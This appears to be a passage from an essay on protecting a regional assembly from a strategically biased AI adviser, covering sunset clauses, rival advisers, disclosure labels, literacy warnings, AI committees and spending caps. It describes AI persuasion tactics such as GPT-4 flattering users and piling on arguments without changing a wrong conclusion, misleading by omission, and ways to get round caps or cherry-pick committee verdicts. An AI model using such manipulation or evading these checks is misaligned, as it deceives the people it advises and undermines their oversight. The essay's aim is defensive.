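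A sunset clause can help a strategic adviser by winning over people who would oppose a permanent measure. According to Ali and colleagues, Senator Dianne Feinstein called the end dates in the Bush tax cuts "critical to my decision to support this legislation". Congress extended the cuts before those dates arrived. If a doubtful legislator would gain 2 from a temporary law but then lose 10 if it were renewed, she should support it only if the chance of renewal is below 20 per cent. An adviser who thinks renewal is 80 per cent likely could truthfully tell her that the law will expire unless members vote to keep it, without mentioning that forecast, so she should ask how likely renewal is as well as when the law expires.

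### Can an adviser plan that far ahead?

An adviser has to predict how people will respond to a measure before it can plan around their safeguards. Even an AI system that is very good at forecasting events a few months ahead may be unable to predict how an assembly will vote in ten years.

Long plans are also fragile. If a plan depends on five predictions in a row, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, it will succeed only about a third of the time.

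But an adviser that stays in the job can adjust. If it could try a second approach whenever the first failed, with the same chance of success, the plan would succeed about four times in five. The agenda setter in Ali and colleagues' model also adjusts, choosing each proposal only after seeing the last vote. The limits of forecasting therefore protect better against an adviser that writes one report than against one that is present at every stage. A region could change advisers between stages and ask independent forecasters at the outset how likely each later vote is to stop the plan.

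Rival advisers offer more protection, at least in theory. Suppose a defence lawyer can order another investigation after the prosecutor's. Of the 60 defendants whom the first investigation pointed to, 30 are guilty. If the second proves two of them guilty and reveals nothing about the rest, 28 of the remaining 58 are guilty, which is slightly less than half, so the judge acquits all 58. The prosecutor now gets two convictions instead of 60. He would do better with a perfect investigation, which would give him 30 and leave the defence nothing to add. In the hospital example, residents of the valleys could do what the defence lawyer does if they had the money to commission a study.

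Evidence about rival AI advisers is less encouraging. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that, in its experiments, AI models tended to choose the side the judge already favoured. When they argued in turn, the second speaker had an advantage. The models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs, although evaluators tended to rate their arguments for the opposite side as better. It is unclear whether more capable models behave the same way. An assembly could guard against these effects by assigning the sides and requiring both systems to submit their arguments at the same time.

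### Warnings and disclosure

Since August 2026, the European Union has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. This rule probably does little to limit persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent one. At least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so few could have learned this from the label.

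A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. Such disclosure depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot, so the researchers recommend making it legally binding and open to audit. They also warn that disclosure may have less effect as people get used to it.

A general warning about AI persuasion does not depend on the adviser's honesty. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that AI systems can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly reduce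 general trust in AI.

A warning may not change the outcome even if it halves the number of people who are persuaded. In the earlier referendum example, conversations with every opponent raised support for the hospital plan from 45 to about 57 per cent. If half as many people changed their minds, the plan would still pass with about 51 per cent.

Warnings may also work less well on some subjects. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. This could be because the evidence against those theories is strong, in which case people were right to be persuaded anyway. An adviser's motive matters more when there are good arguments on both sides and the adviser can choose which to mention. But people cannot tell from a warning which claims are misleading, and a warning that halved the influence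 of good advice would do harm.

### Questioning the adviser and asking other AI systems

Assembly members might prefer to question the adviser directly. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check the work of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They had to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they challenged the model's recommendation, it gave more figures to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to try harder, but did not change its conclusion. When they challenged it again, it used an even wider range of arguments.

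*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 may be only those who tried to check the answers. The study suggests that questioning an AI system can leave people more convinced of a wrong answer. It does not suggest that GPT-4 was planning anything, and newer models may respond differently. The researchers recommend checking an AI system's claims outside the conversation and using separate AI systems to criticise its work.

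Those critics need testing too. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five AI agents debate policy questions for 20 rounds and choose between three options. They used 12 scenarios and first removed all randomness, so that repeating a question exactly produced the same debate. Even then, changing a question's wording or layout without changing its meaning often changed the committee's decision. On commercial AI services, debates diverged even when the questions were identical.

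Anyone who wants a particular verdict can exploit this instability. Suppose the committee supports the hospital plan under three in ten wordings of the question. Someone who tries five wordings at random has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one favourable verdict, and could report only that one. An assembly should therefore have someone independent put the question in many wordings and publish every answer. If the answers differ, the committee's support should count for little.

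Agents on the committee were often less sensitive to wording when they judged the question separately instead of debating it. When Shimao and colleagues limited the agents' memory to fewer of the earlier arguments, the divergence fell in all four scenarios where they tried it. A more stable committee could still be wrong every time, so the region would also need to compare the committee's verdicts with evidence from elsewhere.

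### Safeguards that need no trust in the adviser

Some safeguards limit the damage whatever the adviser intends. If the region may not commit more than 20 million in unrecoverable money until an independent study is finished, bad advice cannot cost its budget more than that before then. The cap has to include guarantees and cancellation fees as well as payments, because otherwise the adviser could recommend commitments that do not count towards it. A minimum waiting period also works even if the adviser cannot be trusted, as long as the assembly cannot easily waive it when the adviser says the matter is urgent.

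A working alternative protects the region after it has built the large hospital. Suppose keeping two small hospitals fully staffed for the large hospital's first two years would cost 80 million, and would save the region 250 million if the large hospital failed. This is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 32 per cent, so the region should pay for it if the chance is 40 per cent.

But an adviser who opposes the fallback could put the chance of failure at 10 per cent and make it look wasteful. So the assembly can still depend on the adviser's figures when it decides whether to pay for a safeguard, even one that requires no trust once it is in place. The region could avoid this by adopting a rule, before any particular project comes up, that requires a fallback for every project above a certain size. The rule would sometimes waste money. If the chance of failure really was 10 per cent,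 the region would pay 80 million for protection worth 25 million on average.

Honest advice can create the same need for a fallback. Suppose the adviser says truthfully that the hospital has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding and that the region will probably build it. The assembly approves the plan, and other people begin to rely on the new hospital. If the hospital then fails, the region will find it just as hard to go back as if the adviser had deceived it. The assembly can therefore insist on a fallback without showing, or even suspecting, that its adviser is biased.
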